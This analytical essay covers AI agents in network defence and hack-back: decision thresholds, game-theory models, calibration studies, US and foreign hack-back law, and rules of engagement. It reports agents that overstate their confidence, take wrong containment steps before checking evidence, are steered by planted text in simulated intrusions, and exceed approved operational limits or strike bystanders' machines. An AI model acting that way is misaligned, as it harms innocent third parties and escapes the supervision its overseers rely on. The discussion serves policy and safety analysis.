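Temporary containment is therefore better than destruction when it stops most of the damage, does little harm itself, and gives somebody time to find out more. These conditions hold for most suspicious machines on a defender's own network. Destruction is better when a mistake would do little harm. If a lobby display has a clean copy ready to install, a mistaken wipe might do 2 units of harm. An agent that is 80% sure would then avoid only 0.4 units of expected harm by waiting, which is too little to justify taking up anyone's attention.

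Destruction may also be better when containment does not stop the loss. Once the HSE's attackers had uploaded files to a sharing website, blocking the site from inside the network would not have affected the copy already there, and each hour of delay gave the attackers more time to download it. But if they had already downloaded it, deleting the copy would have saved nothing, so the urgency lowers $B$ as well as making delay more harmful.

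### When hack-back would benefit society

*Optimal Hackback* (Kesan and Majuca, 2010) uses game theory to analyze when a victim should strike back, and concludes that neither a total ban nor unrestricted permission is best. Their working paper, *Hacking Back*, gives the full model.

A hacker decides whether to attack a firm. The firm can sue, hack back, or simply repair the damage. Hacking back requires tracing the attacker, at a cost $C$, and the trace leads to the hacker with probability $p$ and otherwise to an innocent third party, whom the firm must compensate. If $q$ is the chance that an attack really happened, hacking back beats repairing when

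$$q\,[\,pB - (1-p)H\,] > C$$

With the numbers from the server example, the term in brackets is 20. If half of the suspected attacks are real, hacking back is worthwhile only if a trace costs less than 10. An intrusion detection system helps because $q$ is higher after it raises an alarm.

Whether hackers attack depends on how strongly the law is enforced. If the expected fine exceeds the gain from hacking, nobody attacks and nobody needs to hack back. If enforcement is somewhat weaker, hackers attack every time unless firms might hack back, in which case they attack only some of the time. If enforcement is very weak, they attack even when firms might hack back, and hacking back only limits the damage. Allowing hack-back helps society in the last two cases if its benefits cover the cost of tracing and hacking is a net loss to society. Otherwise it makes no difference.

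Firms would still hack back too often, because they ignore damage to the hacker's computers, which Kesan and Majuca count as a loss to society. Without liability, firms would also ignore harm to bystanders. Kesan and Majuca would allow hack-back only when the police and courts are ineffective or impractical, the chance of hitting the hacker is relatively high, and the damage it prevents exceeds the likely damage to third parties. The firm could use no more force than necessary and would have to pay for any harm to bystanders.

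That last condition matters a great deal. Kesan and Majuca acknowledge that some bystanders will not notice that anyone hit them and that others will find suing too expensive. The owner of a hijacked router is the kind of bystander who would never sue. If two-thirds of injured bystanders never sue, a firm facing $B = 100$ and $H = 300$ expects to pay only 100 for a mistake, so it strikes at 50% certainty instead of 75%.

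The model also assumes that $p$ depends only on the tracing technology. But an attacker can determine $p$ by provoking a bank's agent into striking a hospital, and compensating the hospital afterwards would not discourage the attacker.

### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

Kesan and Majuca model a single hacker. When there are several possible attackers, punishing the wrong one also lets the guilty one escape. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem for states.

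At most one of several potential attackers gets a chance to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which may miss an attack, raise a false alarm or point to the wrong attacker, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. The attackers know how reliable this signal is. Punishing the guilty attacker is worth $y$ to the defender, and punishing an innocent one is worth $y - 1$, a loss. The defender therefore punishes a suspect when its belief in that suspect's guilt exceeds $1 - y$. This is the threshold $H/(B+H)$ again, with $B = y$ and $H = 1 - y$.

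The main result is that attackers can hide behind one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and suspects the others less, so the others attack more too. For the same reason, an attacker using a false flag is likely to pose as someone who is already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because it gains most that way.

Better evidence can lead to more attacks. In one example, the defender punishes only if it is at least 50% sure. A suspicious signal follows three-quarters of attacks and appears a quarter of the time when there is no attack. The attacker settles on attacking a quarter of the time. Then the defender learns to recognise a snippet of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it after a quarter of attacks. A suspicious signal without the snippet is now weaker evidence than before, so the defender punishes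 less often when it sees one, and the attacker responds by attacking a third of the time.

In another example, a defender faces two attackers. It starts to detect attacks by one of them that it used to miss, but these look like the other's work. It can no longer be sure enough that either one is responsible, so it stops retaliating and both attack at every opportunity. Some improvements always help, such as reducing false alarms or improving detection without making identification less accurate.

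In the model, deterrence improves if the defender can commit in advance to retaliating, even when it would later prefer not to. This favors automation, because a program that retaliates whenever a condition holds is about as firm a commitment as anyone can make. But the best commitment is selective. As attacks become rarer, a larger share of weak signals are false alarms, and the defender may do better to retaliate less after them. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a short policy article by the same researchers, recommends hitting back hard when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it is unclear, as it nearly always is to an agent in the first hour of an intrusion.

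Giving the defender a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because a defender who is unsure will use it instead of the stronger one. Temporary containment might have this effect. But I doubt this matters much for most defensive agents, because deterrence works only if the punishment reaches the attacker, and wiping a hijacked relay harms the server's owner while barely affecting the attacker.

The model also has no bystanders, since everyone the defender might punish is a potential attacker. The game ends with the punishment, so the model can count losses from escalation only as part of the loss from a mistake.

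### When stated confidence is wrong

All these thresholds require a trustworthy $p$. An agent's confidence is calibrated if 80% of the judgements it makes with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that calibration alone isn't enough. An agent that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% for every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which cases to act on.

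In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models judge finished work. Coding agents attempted 100 hard software tasks, and another agent running on the same model reviewed each patch and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
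| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If a bad patch does as much harm as a good one prevents, an agent should install a patch only when it is more than 50% likely to work. On these averages, all three models would install patches that usually fail. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

Statistical rescaling can correct a model's average confidence, and it nearly eliminated the calibration error for GPT-5.2 Codex. But given one successful patch and one failed patch, the model's estimate was higher for the successful one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After rescaling, its estimates would be near 35% for almost every patch, which is accurate on average but nearly useless for telling good patches from bad ones.

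Newer studies find the same bias in other settings. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), stated confidence consistently exceeded the success rate, although it still helped to rank cases. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. A defensive agent with this pattern would ask for approval in routine cases and act without it in the hardest ones.

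Training can help an agent estimate its chances of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding agents for confidence that matched their eventual results, which made their early estimates useful for predicting failure. The agents were small models playing text-based games, so it is unclear how far this carries over to network defence.

The CrowdStrike study is the closest to real conditions. Khanna and colleagues found that once their model had reasoned its way to a verdict, it assigned that verdict nearly 100% probability, whether right or wrong. They trained a second model to estimate from the reasoning whether the verdict was correct. Of the high-confidence benign verdicts, 98.0% were right on the data used to tune the system, but only 90.8% were right on the following week's alerts. Suppose the company had chosen 98% as its break-even point because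 wrongly closing an alert costs 49 times what correctly closing one saves. At 90.8%, each closure would lose on average 3.6 times what a correct closure saves.

Even a true 98% can mislead, because it is an average. Suppose an agent closes 90 alerts on which it is right 99.9% of the time and ten on which it is right 81% of the time. It is right about 98% of the time overall, but the rule applies to each action separately, and those ten closures fall far below the threshold.

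Agents that can act show the same problem as agents that only judge. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated intrusions each, with tools to isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. Whenever a model acted, it correctly identified the real threat. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also took at least one wrong containment step in 45% of incidents, and GPT-5.2 did so in 82.5%. Three of the models took more than half of their containment actions before fetching trusted evidence about the target, and the fourth took nearly half of its actions before doing so.

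Those percentages make the agents look worse than they were, because a single mistake counts against the whole incident. The models took about 0.43 wrong steps for every correct one, so roughly 70% of their actions were right. By the formula, that is accurate enough if a wrong action does less than about 2.3 times the harm that a correct one prevents. Acting on an office laptop might meet that condition, but acting on a computer that delivers blood results would not. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may show more restraint.

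The simulation's own scoring shows how training for such restraint could go wrong. It gives one point for a correct containment and takes away half a point for a wrong one, which implies that an agent should act once it is 33% sure. It also caps the penalties. DeepSeek 3.2 earned the highest score while making a mistake in 65% of incidents, and Barnes warns that the scores hide operational failure.

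### An attacker who changes the odds

The intrusions in *OpenSec* also contained text that an attacker had planted to steer the agent. Crude instructions rarely worked, but those written to fit the incident led the agents to use a name or address from the planted text in 15% to 25% of cases.

An attacker can undermine this rule in a way that better calibration cannot fully repair. Planted text, or hijacked machines disguised as the attacker's own, can make an agent wrong more often without lowering its stated confidence. The attacker also chooses the target of the agent's action and will prefer one where a mistake does the most harm, so $H$ rises as $p$ falls. A threshold based on past accuracy and average harm is therefore too low for an action that an attacker may want the agent to take.

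### Losses nobody can price

Often nobody knows $H$. Rearranging the formula sometimes avoids the need for an exact figure. An agent that is right with probability $p$ should act only if

$$H < \frac{p}{1-p}\,B$$

If an agent is 90% sure, the harm from a mistaken action can be at most nine times the benefit of a correct one. At 99%, it can be at most 99 times. A hospital's managers may be unable to put a number on the harm of a missed dialysis session, but they can probably agree that it is worse than 99 infected laptops. If so, an agent that is 99% sure should not risk causing a missed session to protect one laptop.

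An agent should account for rare disasters because they can dominate the average harm from a mistake. Suppose wiping an unknown server by mistake does 10 units of harm in 99 cases out of 100 and 100,000 in the remaining case, perhaps because that server runs part of a power grid. The average harm is about 1,010, so with $B = 100$ the agent should be at least 91% sure before acting. A defender who considered only the typical mistake would act when just 9% sure.

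If the worst case is bad enough, the rule effectively bans the agent from acting. When a mistake could do 10,000 times as much harm as a correct action would do good, the agent would have to be more than 99.99% sure, and nobody could collect enough solved cases to check whether that confidence was justified.

### Ten thousand decisions

It is hard to test whether an agent meets even an ordinary threshold. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly and raised no false alarms on the 50 harmless ones. But a model with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 50 right. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 harmless alerts without a false alarm.

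An agent that is right 99% of the time makes about 100 mistakes in 10,000 actions. If each action passes the threshold, the benefits still outweigh the mistakes on average, as long as the harm simply adds up. It may not when many agents make the same mistake at once. If one hospital's agent wrongly disconnects its emergency department, ambulances can go elsewhere, but if every hospital in the region runs the same agent and all of them disconnect on the same morning, there may be nowhere to go. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but each one does much more harm in the second.

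Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake because they respond to the same input in much the same way. A harmless software update that resembles malware could trigger defensive action by all of them within minutes.

A second opinion from a different model helps less than it seems to. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they fail on the same cases, and then their agreement is no evidence that they are right. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the three models predicted whether each task would succeed before any work began. They agreed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those agreements were correct. When told to look for faults, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. These were coding tasks, and there is little direct evidence on shared errors among defensive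 agents.

A defender can reduce the risk by spreading the actions out over time. An agent that plans to wipe 500 machines can isolate them all, save a full image of one, wipe that machine, and have somebody examine the image before it wipes the rest. The delay does little harm if isolation is already holding the attacker back. Spreading out the wipes doesn't help if the isolation itself is the mistake, so an agent that controls hundreds of important machines needs a limit on how many it may isolate at once.

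## Whether private defenders may hack back

An agent may have no legal right to access an attacker's server, even if it is 99.9% sure that it has found the right one. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law that makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, which can mean just reading a file. A separate clause forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by sending a program or command.

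### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

The CFAA covers nearly every computer connected to the internet, including computers abroad whose use affects American commerce or communications. It contains no exception for victims, so a company has no more right than anyone else to enter an intruder's computer, even if the intruder stole its files. The Justice Department has long advised victims against doing so.

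The offence depends on permission, so only the columns of the earlier grid matter. A hospital in Ohio may wipe every disk it owns, even if doing so would be unwise. But if its agent finds the attackers' password in their malware and logs in to their file-sharing account to list the stolen files, the hospital has probably broken the law, even though the agent changed nothing. Knowing a password doesn't give the agent permission to use it. Anyone who suffers enough loss from an unauthorised intrusion, usually at least $5,000 within a year, can also sue the intruder.

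The exemption in Section 1030(f) has become very important. It covers lawfully authorized investigative, protective and intelligence work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. A private company is not such an agency, but it might be able to work for one.

### Baker, Kerr and Volokh

In *The Hackback Debate*, an exchange of blog posts from 2012, three lawyers argued over whether a victim might have some authority to hack back. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, thought the law was less clear than prosecutors suggest. The CFAA does not define authorisation, and victims keep their rights in stolen data. Baker argued that those rights might entitle a victim to follow the data onto the thief's computer. Orin Kerr, a law professor and former computer-crime prosecutor, answered that the CFAA protects computers, so only whoever controls a computer can authorise access to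 it. Baker's reading seems to go too far, because it might also give anyone whose photograph is on a company's server some right to break in and retrieve it.

Eugene Volokh, also a law professor, relied on the common law, which has long let people use reasonable force to defend their property. Courts sometimes allow such defences even when a criminal statute doesn't mention them, so a victim who hacked back might have a defence at trial. Volokh did not claim that this made hacking back good policy. Kerr doubted that the defence extends to computer intrusions.

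Kerr probably has the better reading, since Congress wrote an exemption into the CFAA for police and intelligence agencies but not for victims. The other two arguments are also weakest when the defender breaks into a bystander's hijacked machine, which is where tracing an attack often leads. Using an AI agent weakens them further, because a defence of property normally depends on what the defender reasonably believed, and it is unclear whose belief a court would examine if the agent acted while everyone responsible for it was asleep.

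### Arguments over changing the law

Supporters of hack-back argue that the police cannot keep up. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts Americans' reported losses to cyber-enabled crime in 2025 at more than $20.8 billion. Many of the criminals live in countries that will not arrest them. Security companies often see an attack before any government does, and they employ people who could disrupt it.

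Opponents can accept all of this and still argue that a shortage of police justifies hiring help but doesn't justify letting each victim choose a target. The $20.8 billion is also a poor measure of what hack-back could save, because the fact sheet's examples include impersonation scams and sextortion. In these crimes the criminal persuades or threatens somebody, so an agent guarding a company's network would not detect them.

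A related argument for hacking back is that attackers currently risk nothing. If a gang lost a server every time it attacked, attacking would become more expensive. This works only if the server belongs to the gang and is not a hijacked relay.

Victims may also want their data back. Deleting stolen files from a server helps only if the thieves have no other copy, which the victim can rarely know. The company that runs the server can remove the files without breaking in, although it may be slow to answer or may be working with the criminals.

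The best real example for supporters of hacking back is probably Google's response to a 2009 intrusion from China. The *New York Times* reported in January 2010 that Google's engineers had gained access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source. They found signs there that the same hackers had attacked at least 33 other companies, which could then learn that they were victims too. No prosecution is known to have followed. But Google's engineers were people who looked around and took time to interpret what they saw, and the public reports do not describe them destroying anything.

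The most serious objection to hack-back is that it may hit the wrong target. Supporters would respond by limiting the right to skilled firms that are very confident of the attacker's identity. That would help prevent ordinary mistakes, but it would help less when an attacker deliberately provokes a victim into striking a third party, which Kerr (2005), in *Virtual Crime, Virtual Deterrence*, called a "bankshot" attack. Legalising hack-back would make this trick more useful because more victims would strike back.

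The usual proposal for injured bystanders is compensation, but Kesan and Majuca acknowledged that many bystanders would never sue. A clinic whose server stopped working after a counterattack, for example, would probably assume that the server had failed on its own.

Hack-back can also ruin an investigation if a victim's agent wipes a server the police are already watching. Defenders could tell the police first and wait for an answer, but then they lose much of the speed that made an agent attractive. *License to Hack?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that if a company works with prosecutors and an operation leads to a criminal trial, defence lawyers may demand the company's code and methods and cross-examine its staff in open court.

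Of the objections to hacking back, foreign law is the hardest for Congress to resolve by changing a statute. Most countries criminalise unauthorised access, and the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime obliges its members to do so. If Congress allowed a Texan company to disable a server in Frankfurt, German prosecutors could still charge the company's staff. They might not bother if the server belonged to a ransomware gang, but the company could not count on that if the server turned out to belong to a German hospital.

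### Bills that failed, and the 2026 strategy

Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019 to amend the CFAA. The bill would have given victims of a persistent intrusion a defence against prosecution if they entered the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the continuing attack or monitor the attacker's behaviour. They would first have had to notify the FBI and receive an acknowledgement.

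The bill excluded most of what an aggressive agent might do. A defender could not destroy other people's data, recklessly cause injury or financial loss, or intentionally break into an intermediary's computer, including a hijacked relay. Defenders could probe a relay only as far as attribution required. They often cannot tell whether a machine is a relay until they are inside it, but a defender who honestly mistook a relay for the attacker's own server would probably have kept the defence, because the exclusion for intermediaries covered only intentional intrusion. The relay's owner could still have sued. Neither version of the bill got out of committee.

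Other legislators proposed reviving letters of marque, licences under which private ships once captured enemy vessels and kept part of the proceeds. The US Constitution lets Congress grant them. In August 2025 David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, introduced the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act. It would let the president license private parties to act against foreign members of criminal enterprises that the president holds responsible for cyber attacks on the United States, and require the licence holders to post a bond. Similar bills proposed using privateers against drug cartels. None of these bills had become law when the White House acted on its own in August 2026.

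Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) described a draft national strategy that would enlist companies against criminal and state-sponsored hackers. The final strategy of March 2026 promised to "unleash the private sector" by giving companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, but did not expressly authorise them to hack anyone. Shortly after its release, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said he was not talking about companies taking part in an offensive campaign, according to Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program*. Defense One (2026) found in interviews during and after an industry conference that contractors were left unsure where defence ended and offence began.

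### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

The answer came five months later in a presidential memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It orders the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security to set up a programme in which vetted American companies hack foreign criminal groups for the government. The companies may carry out surveillance operations, which secretly enter computers to collect information, and effects operations, which manipulate, disrupt or destroy computers or the data on them.

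The scheme depends on government control. Each department names an executive director, and companies sign contracts with one of the departments. Any action is "exclusively conducted on behalf of and under the supervision of the Federal Government". *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) explains that this wording is meant to bring the companies under the section 1030(f) exemption. No court has directly decided whether the exemption protects a private company working for an agency. Police have usually had a court order for botnet takedowns or have worked with foreign partners, so judges have had little reason to consider how far the exemption goes.

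Under the programme, a hospital under attack can pass what it knows to a participating company, which can propose an operation for the government to approve or refuse. The hospital gets no new right to strike, so Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026), another law firm's analysis, is only partly right to call the programme hack-back. Cooper and Chertoff think the arrangement is closer to ordinary defence contracting.

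The executive directors must review every package (a proposal for an operation) and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. The public text has no exception for emergencies. Before approval, officials must also check that the operation does not conflict with the work of other agencies, including the military and the intelligence services. This process would very likely take at least the four hours and ten minutes that passed between the first encryption at the HSE and the decision to disconnect. The programme may be useful for taking down a gang's servers over several weeks, but it will rarely stop an attack in progress.

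The directors may not approve operations that result in "Critical Outcomes", meaning actions *likely* to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. An operation with a 5% chance of killing a patient probably falls outside this definition because death is not likely, though few people would call that risk acceptable in order to shut down a fraud website. The ban also does not cover destruction as such. A company could get approval to erase a server permanently, and the public text does not address whether the damage can be undone. Cooper and Chertoff point out that the memorandum also leaves open whether somebody more senior may approve a Critical Outcome.

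A company that discovers it has gone beyond the approved limits must stop, limit what collected information it keeps, and immediately notify the programme's coordination centre, which tells the Justice Department. The White House text gives only American examples of exceeding the limits: hitting a US person, a computer in the United States, or a computer that a US person controls. A company that comes to believe its operation may kill someone must also notify the centre at once, but the public text does not require it to stop while it waits for a reply. Nothing requires anyone to tell the owner of a computer that the company hit by mistake, although courts required the FBI to notify owners when it removed malware from their machines.

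The memorandum lets the departments require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. Forfeiture depends on breach, not harm. A company keeps its money if it follows its instructions and destroys a clinic's server because the intelligence was wrong, but it may lose the money if its agent takes one harmless but unapproved step. The memorandum also does not set the money aside for bystanders. Kesan and Majuca wanted liability to make the firm bear the harm it causes, and the bond does not do this.

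The text also directs the coordination centre to "utilize automation to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate". Crowell & Moring take this as encouragement for automation in general, but the sentence is about the government's own centre and follows one about improving procedures. It therefore most naturally refers to administrative work, such as checking whether two agencies are targeting the same server. The public text never mentions AI agents, though a classified annex might.

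### Criminals who also work for Russia

Companies may target only groups that are neither part of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials must assume that a group is a permitted target unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that takes some orders from a spy agency but otherwise steals for itself can therefore be targeted.

Many Russian groups may fit that description. Defense One cites the 2017 charges over the Yahoo breach, in which US prosecutors accused two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, of directing and protecting criminal hackers. One of those hackers also broke into other systems for personal profit. The US Treasury has also linked Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the cybercrime group Evil Corp, to work for the FSB. An investigator who found either man's server might correctly identify the operator without knowing whether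 he was working for the state that day.

The presumption settles such cases in favour of acting. Suppose disrupting a criminal group prevents 100 units of harm, but the same strike on a group run by a foreign spy agency causes 900 by provoking that government. By the threshold in the previous section, the directors should be at least 90% sure that the group is criminal. The presumption makes the group an eligible target even if they are only 60% sure, as long as nobody has clear intelligence of a government connection. The rules would then allow the operation, although officials can still refuse it and the State Department has a say.

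There is a reasonable case for the presumption, because if doubt about a group's ties to the state protected it, Moscow could shield any gang by keeping its links to the gang vague. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told Defense One that the United States could "call the Russians' bluff", because Russia would have to admit a relationship with the group or let it take the damage. Daniel also warned of much greater consequences if a company accidentally struck undercover intelligence officers. Calling the bluff works only if Russia would rather lose the gang than admit to the relationship, and Russia could respond without admitting anything.

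A company that hacks back might itself be the easiest target for retaliation. Crowell & Moring describe how hackers in China responded to the takedown of their Flax Typhoon botnet by flooding their opponent with traffic, and stopped only when they learned that the opponent was the FBI. They might not have stopped if it had been a small security firm.

### Could an agent satisfy these rules?

The directors approve an operation rather than each command, which leaves an agent some room to choose its own steps. Human hackers also choose many of their steps as they go, because they can't know in advance what an unfamiliar server contains. If the directors can approve a plan that leaves those choices to a person, they can presumably approve one that leaves them to software.

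Suppose the directors approve a plan to disable one ransomware gang's control server, at a known address in Moldova, within 48 hours. The plan lists the permitted effects and forbids touching anything else. An agent could try several ways into the server and use the one that works. Nothing in the public text rules this out.

Suppose the agent gets in and finds that the gang moved to another server an hour ago. Following the gang would exceed the plan. The company could ask in advance for approval to disable "any server the gang uses", but then the agent would decide which servers belong to the gang. The memorandum calls for an official framework to ensure that operations hit only eligible groups, and letting the agent make that judgement would make the directors' review nearly meaningless. So under the programme, an agent could probably choose its methods but not its targets.

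Even with a fixed target, "supervision" is difficult to apply to an AI agent. An official can supervise a team that tries one approach every ten minutes, but an agent might try a hundred in that time, and reading its log the next morning is hardly supervision. The procedures could require a person to watch the agent and be able to halt it, or require software outside the agent to block anything the plan forbids.

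The duty to stop has a similar weakness, because it begins when the company *discovers* that something has gone wrong. A person who opens a folder of X-rays on what should be a gang's server is likely to notice the mistake, but an agent may record the folder's name and carry on. The company then won't discover the mistake unless someone reads the log. A company that monitors its agent poorly would therefore have to stop less often than one that monitors it well, unless the procedures also require it to check for mistakes.

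Some limits are hard for any operator to check. An agent can look up where an internet address is registered, but such records are sometimes wrong about where the machine is, and the address reveals little about who controls the machine. An American dentist's website may run on a rented server in Frankfurt, and the agent would have to recognise that a US person controls the system before doing anything to it.

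Crowell & Moring expect autonomous tools to outpace human oversight and exceed their approved limits more often than people do. How often depends on the agent and its controls, which nobody has yet tested under this programme. Because the contract makes the company responsible for any such excess, a careful company would have good reason to restrict its agents much more tightly than the public text requires.

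### What has happened since August

The directors had until 11 October 2026 to establish the programme's procedures, but neither department appears to have published any. Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not settled how to pay companies or protect them. Operations may go ahead only if they comply with the procedures, so the programme had probably not begun hacking anyone by then.

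As of early December 2026, no operation under the programme is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a successful surveillance operation would stay secret. The directors must submit their first status report to two White House officials by 8 February 2027, but the report need not become public.

Reactions have mostly focused on the missing details. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, says these will make or break the effort. Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, told Defense One that the programme might work with robust oversight of targeting, but that there was a large chance of it going wrong. Cairncross has defended the programme, arguing that letting businesses help the government deter cybercrime will benefit all Americans (Geller 2026, *National cyber director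 defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*).

### Who is liable when an agent goes too far

Suppose a participating company's agent has approval to disable one server abroad but, on its own initiative, also disables a second that belongs to a clinic in Texas. The clinic cancels two days of appointments and seeks compensation.

Contractors can sometimes share the government's immunity from lawsuits when they follow its instructions. The Supreme Court recently limited this immunity in Hencely v. Fluor, in which a soldier injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan sued a contractor. Cooper and Chertoff read the decision as denying contractors immunity for conduct that the government did not specifically order or authorise. Nobody authorised the attack on the clinic, so the clinic could probably sue.

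Texas might also prosecute, because states have their own computer-crime laws. Federal officers have some protection from state prosecution under *In re Neagle*, an 1890 case in which California wanted to try a deputy marshal for murder after he shot a man to protect a Supreme Court justice. It is unclear whether a private company could use the same protection. Cooper and Chertoff add that no comparable doctrine protects anyone from federal prosecution, so a company would want a promise not to prosecute, either in its contract or in a separate letter. They warn that an agent that bypasses its limits would by definition be operating outside the government supervision on which the company's legal protection depends.

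If the government put the clinic's server on the target list by mistake, the company has a much better defence because it did what the directors told it to do, although the clinic has lost the same two days. Defense One notes that the public directive does not explain who is responsible when a contractor follows an approved plan based on intelligence that proves wrong.

This gives companies a reason to ask for broadly worded approvals, because fewer of an agent's actions would fall outside them and the company would have a stronger defence. Narrow approvals would be safer for bystanders, so the directors will have to resist some of the wording that companies' lawyers propose. It would also help if the contract made the company pay for bystanders' losses even when it had followed the plan.

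A company outside the programme has none of these protections. The CFAA's main offences require intent, so if the company's defensive agent breaks into a stranger's server without instructions, the company could argue that it never intended the intrusion. Prosecutors could answer that it deliberately released an agent capable of choosing computers to enter. Their argument would be stronger if the agent had done this before, or if the company had told it to stop attackers "by any means". Courts have rarely had to decide how the law treats an intrusion that no person chose. A civil claim for negligence would be easier to bring, because the clinic would only have to show that the company had been careless in what it let the agent do.

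### Japan and Europe

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law that gives public officials the power to hack back. The government planned to put the law fully into operation by 2027. Designated police officers may neutralise a server that attackers are using, for example by deleting the malicious program on it, when leaving it alone could cause serious harm. They can order whoever runs the server to act, or act themselves. If the server is abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister. The prime minister can also order the military to take part when the attack is highly organised, appears to come from abroad and threatens important systems such as power or government networks.

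| | Who may neutralise an attacking server | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 programme | Vetted companies under government contract | Two officials from the departments that run the programme |
| Japan | Designated police officers; the military on the prime minister's order | An independent committee |
| France | State services | The prime minister sets the conditions |
| Switzerland | The intelligence service | The Federal Council, which is the country's government |

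The clearest difference between the Japanese system and the American programme is Japan's independent committee. In the American programme, the people who approve an operation work for the departments that want it done. The Japanese committee normally has to approve a measure beforehand, but when there is no time to ask, officers may act and notify it afterwards. That exception makes the Japanese system better suited to an attack in progress. An agent would also be most tempting in these cases, when the independent check is weakest because the committee reviews the measure only afterwards. The law gives the power to officers, so an agent could at most be an officer's tool.

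France has had a comparable power since 2013. When an attack threatens the country's security, economic strength or capacity to wage war, state services may enter the systems behind the attack to analyse it and neutralise its effects. Switzerland's intelligence service may enter foreign computers that attackers are using against critical infrastructure in Switzerland, and may disrupt, prevent or slow access to information there. The Swiss wording is narrower, and a defender can usually undo a slowdown in access.

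None of these three countries' laws lets a private victim do the same. A French hospital whose agent found the attacking server would have to pass the address to the authorities and keep defending its own network while it waited. The hospital would lose time, but officials could check the address against other victims' reports and might discover that the server belonged to one of those victims.

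## Military rules of engagement and international law

Officials who receive the address of an attacking server must follow their own rules. The basic text for the US armed forces is the Standing Rules of Engagement, issued by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The version whose main text is public dates from 2005, long before anyone had to govern AI agents.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

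Under the standing rules, a unit's commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property that those forces have orders to protect. It includes force that stops US forces from carrying out their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of such force. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and a commander at any level may judge imminence from the facts known at the time.

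Necessity exists once there is a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Proportionality allows a commander to use more force than the attacker did, but the nature, duration and scope of that force may not exceed what a decisive response requires. If there is time, the commander should warn the other side and give it a chance to stop.

A ship's captain does not need permission to shoot down a missile heading for the ship. The president or the defence secretary decides whether to defend foreign forces or property. Senior authorities can also declare a force hostile, and units may then attack it once they identify it, without waiting for it to do anything.

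These tests are much harder to apply to network traffic. A hostile act involves force, and most intrusions are theft or spying, which governments generally do not treat as force. Two intrusions into a military logistics server can look identical until the last command, when one intruder copies files and the other wipes the server on the eve of a deployment. Copying the files would probably not qualify as a hostile act, but wiping the server might, because it impedes the mission.

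Intent is even harder to judge. A fighter pilot who locks targeting radar onto a ship has few innocent reasons for doing so, but a scan of a military network might come from a spy, a saboteur, a criminal who does not know whose network it is, or a university researcher counting insecure devices. Software hidden in a power plant's controls could be used for spying or sabotage, and whoever put it there may not have decided which.

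An agent would have to use a measurable proxy for intent, such as the use of a known attack tool followed by commands that disable backups. The agent can use this pattern to predict what the traffic will do next, which is enough to justify blocking it. But the pattern is weak evidence of what the sender wants or whether the sender owns the machine the traffic came from.

Warnings don't work well in cyberspace. A message sent to a hijacked relay reaches the relay's owner or no one, and one that reaches the intruder reveals that the defender has detected the intrusion. An agent also cannot easily tell when the right to respond has ended, because an intruder who goes quiet may have left or may be hiding.

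Necessity follows from the finding of a hostile act or intent, so an agent that mistakes a scan for the start of an attack will also wrongly conclude that it needs to respond. Judging proportionality requires knowing what else runs on the target, and an agent outside the machine usually lacks that information.

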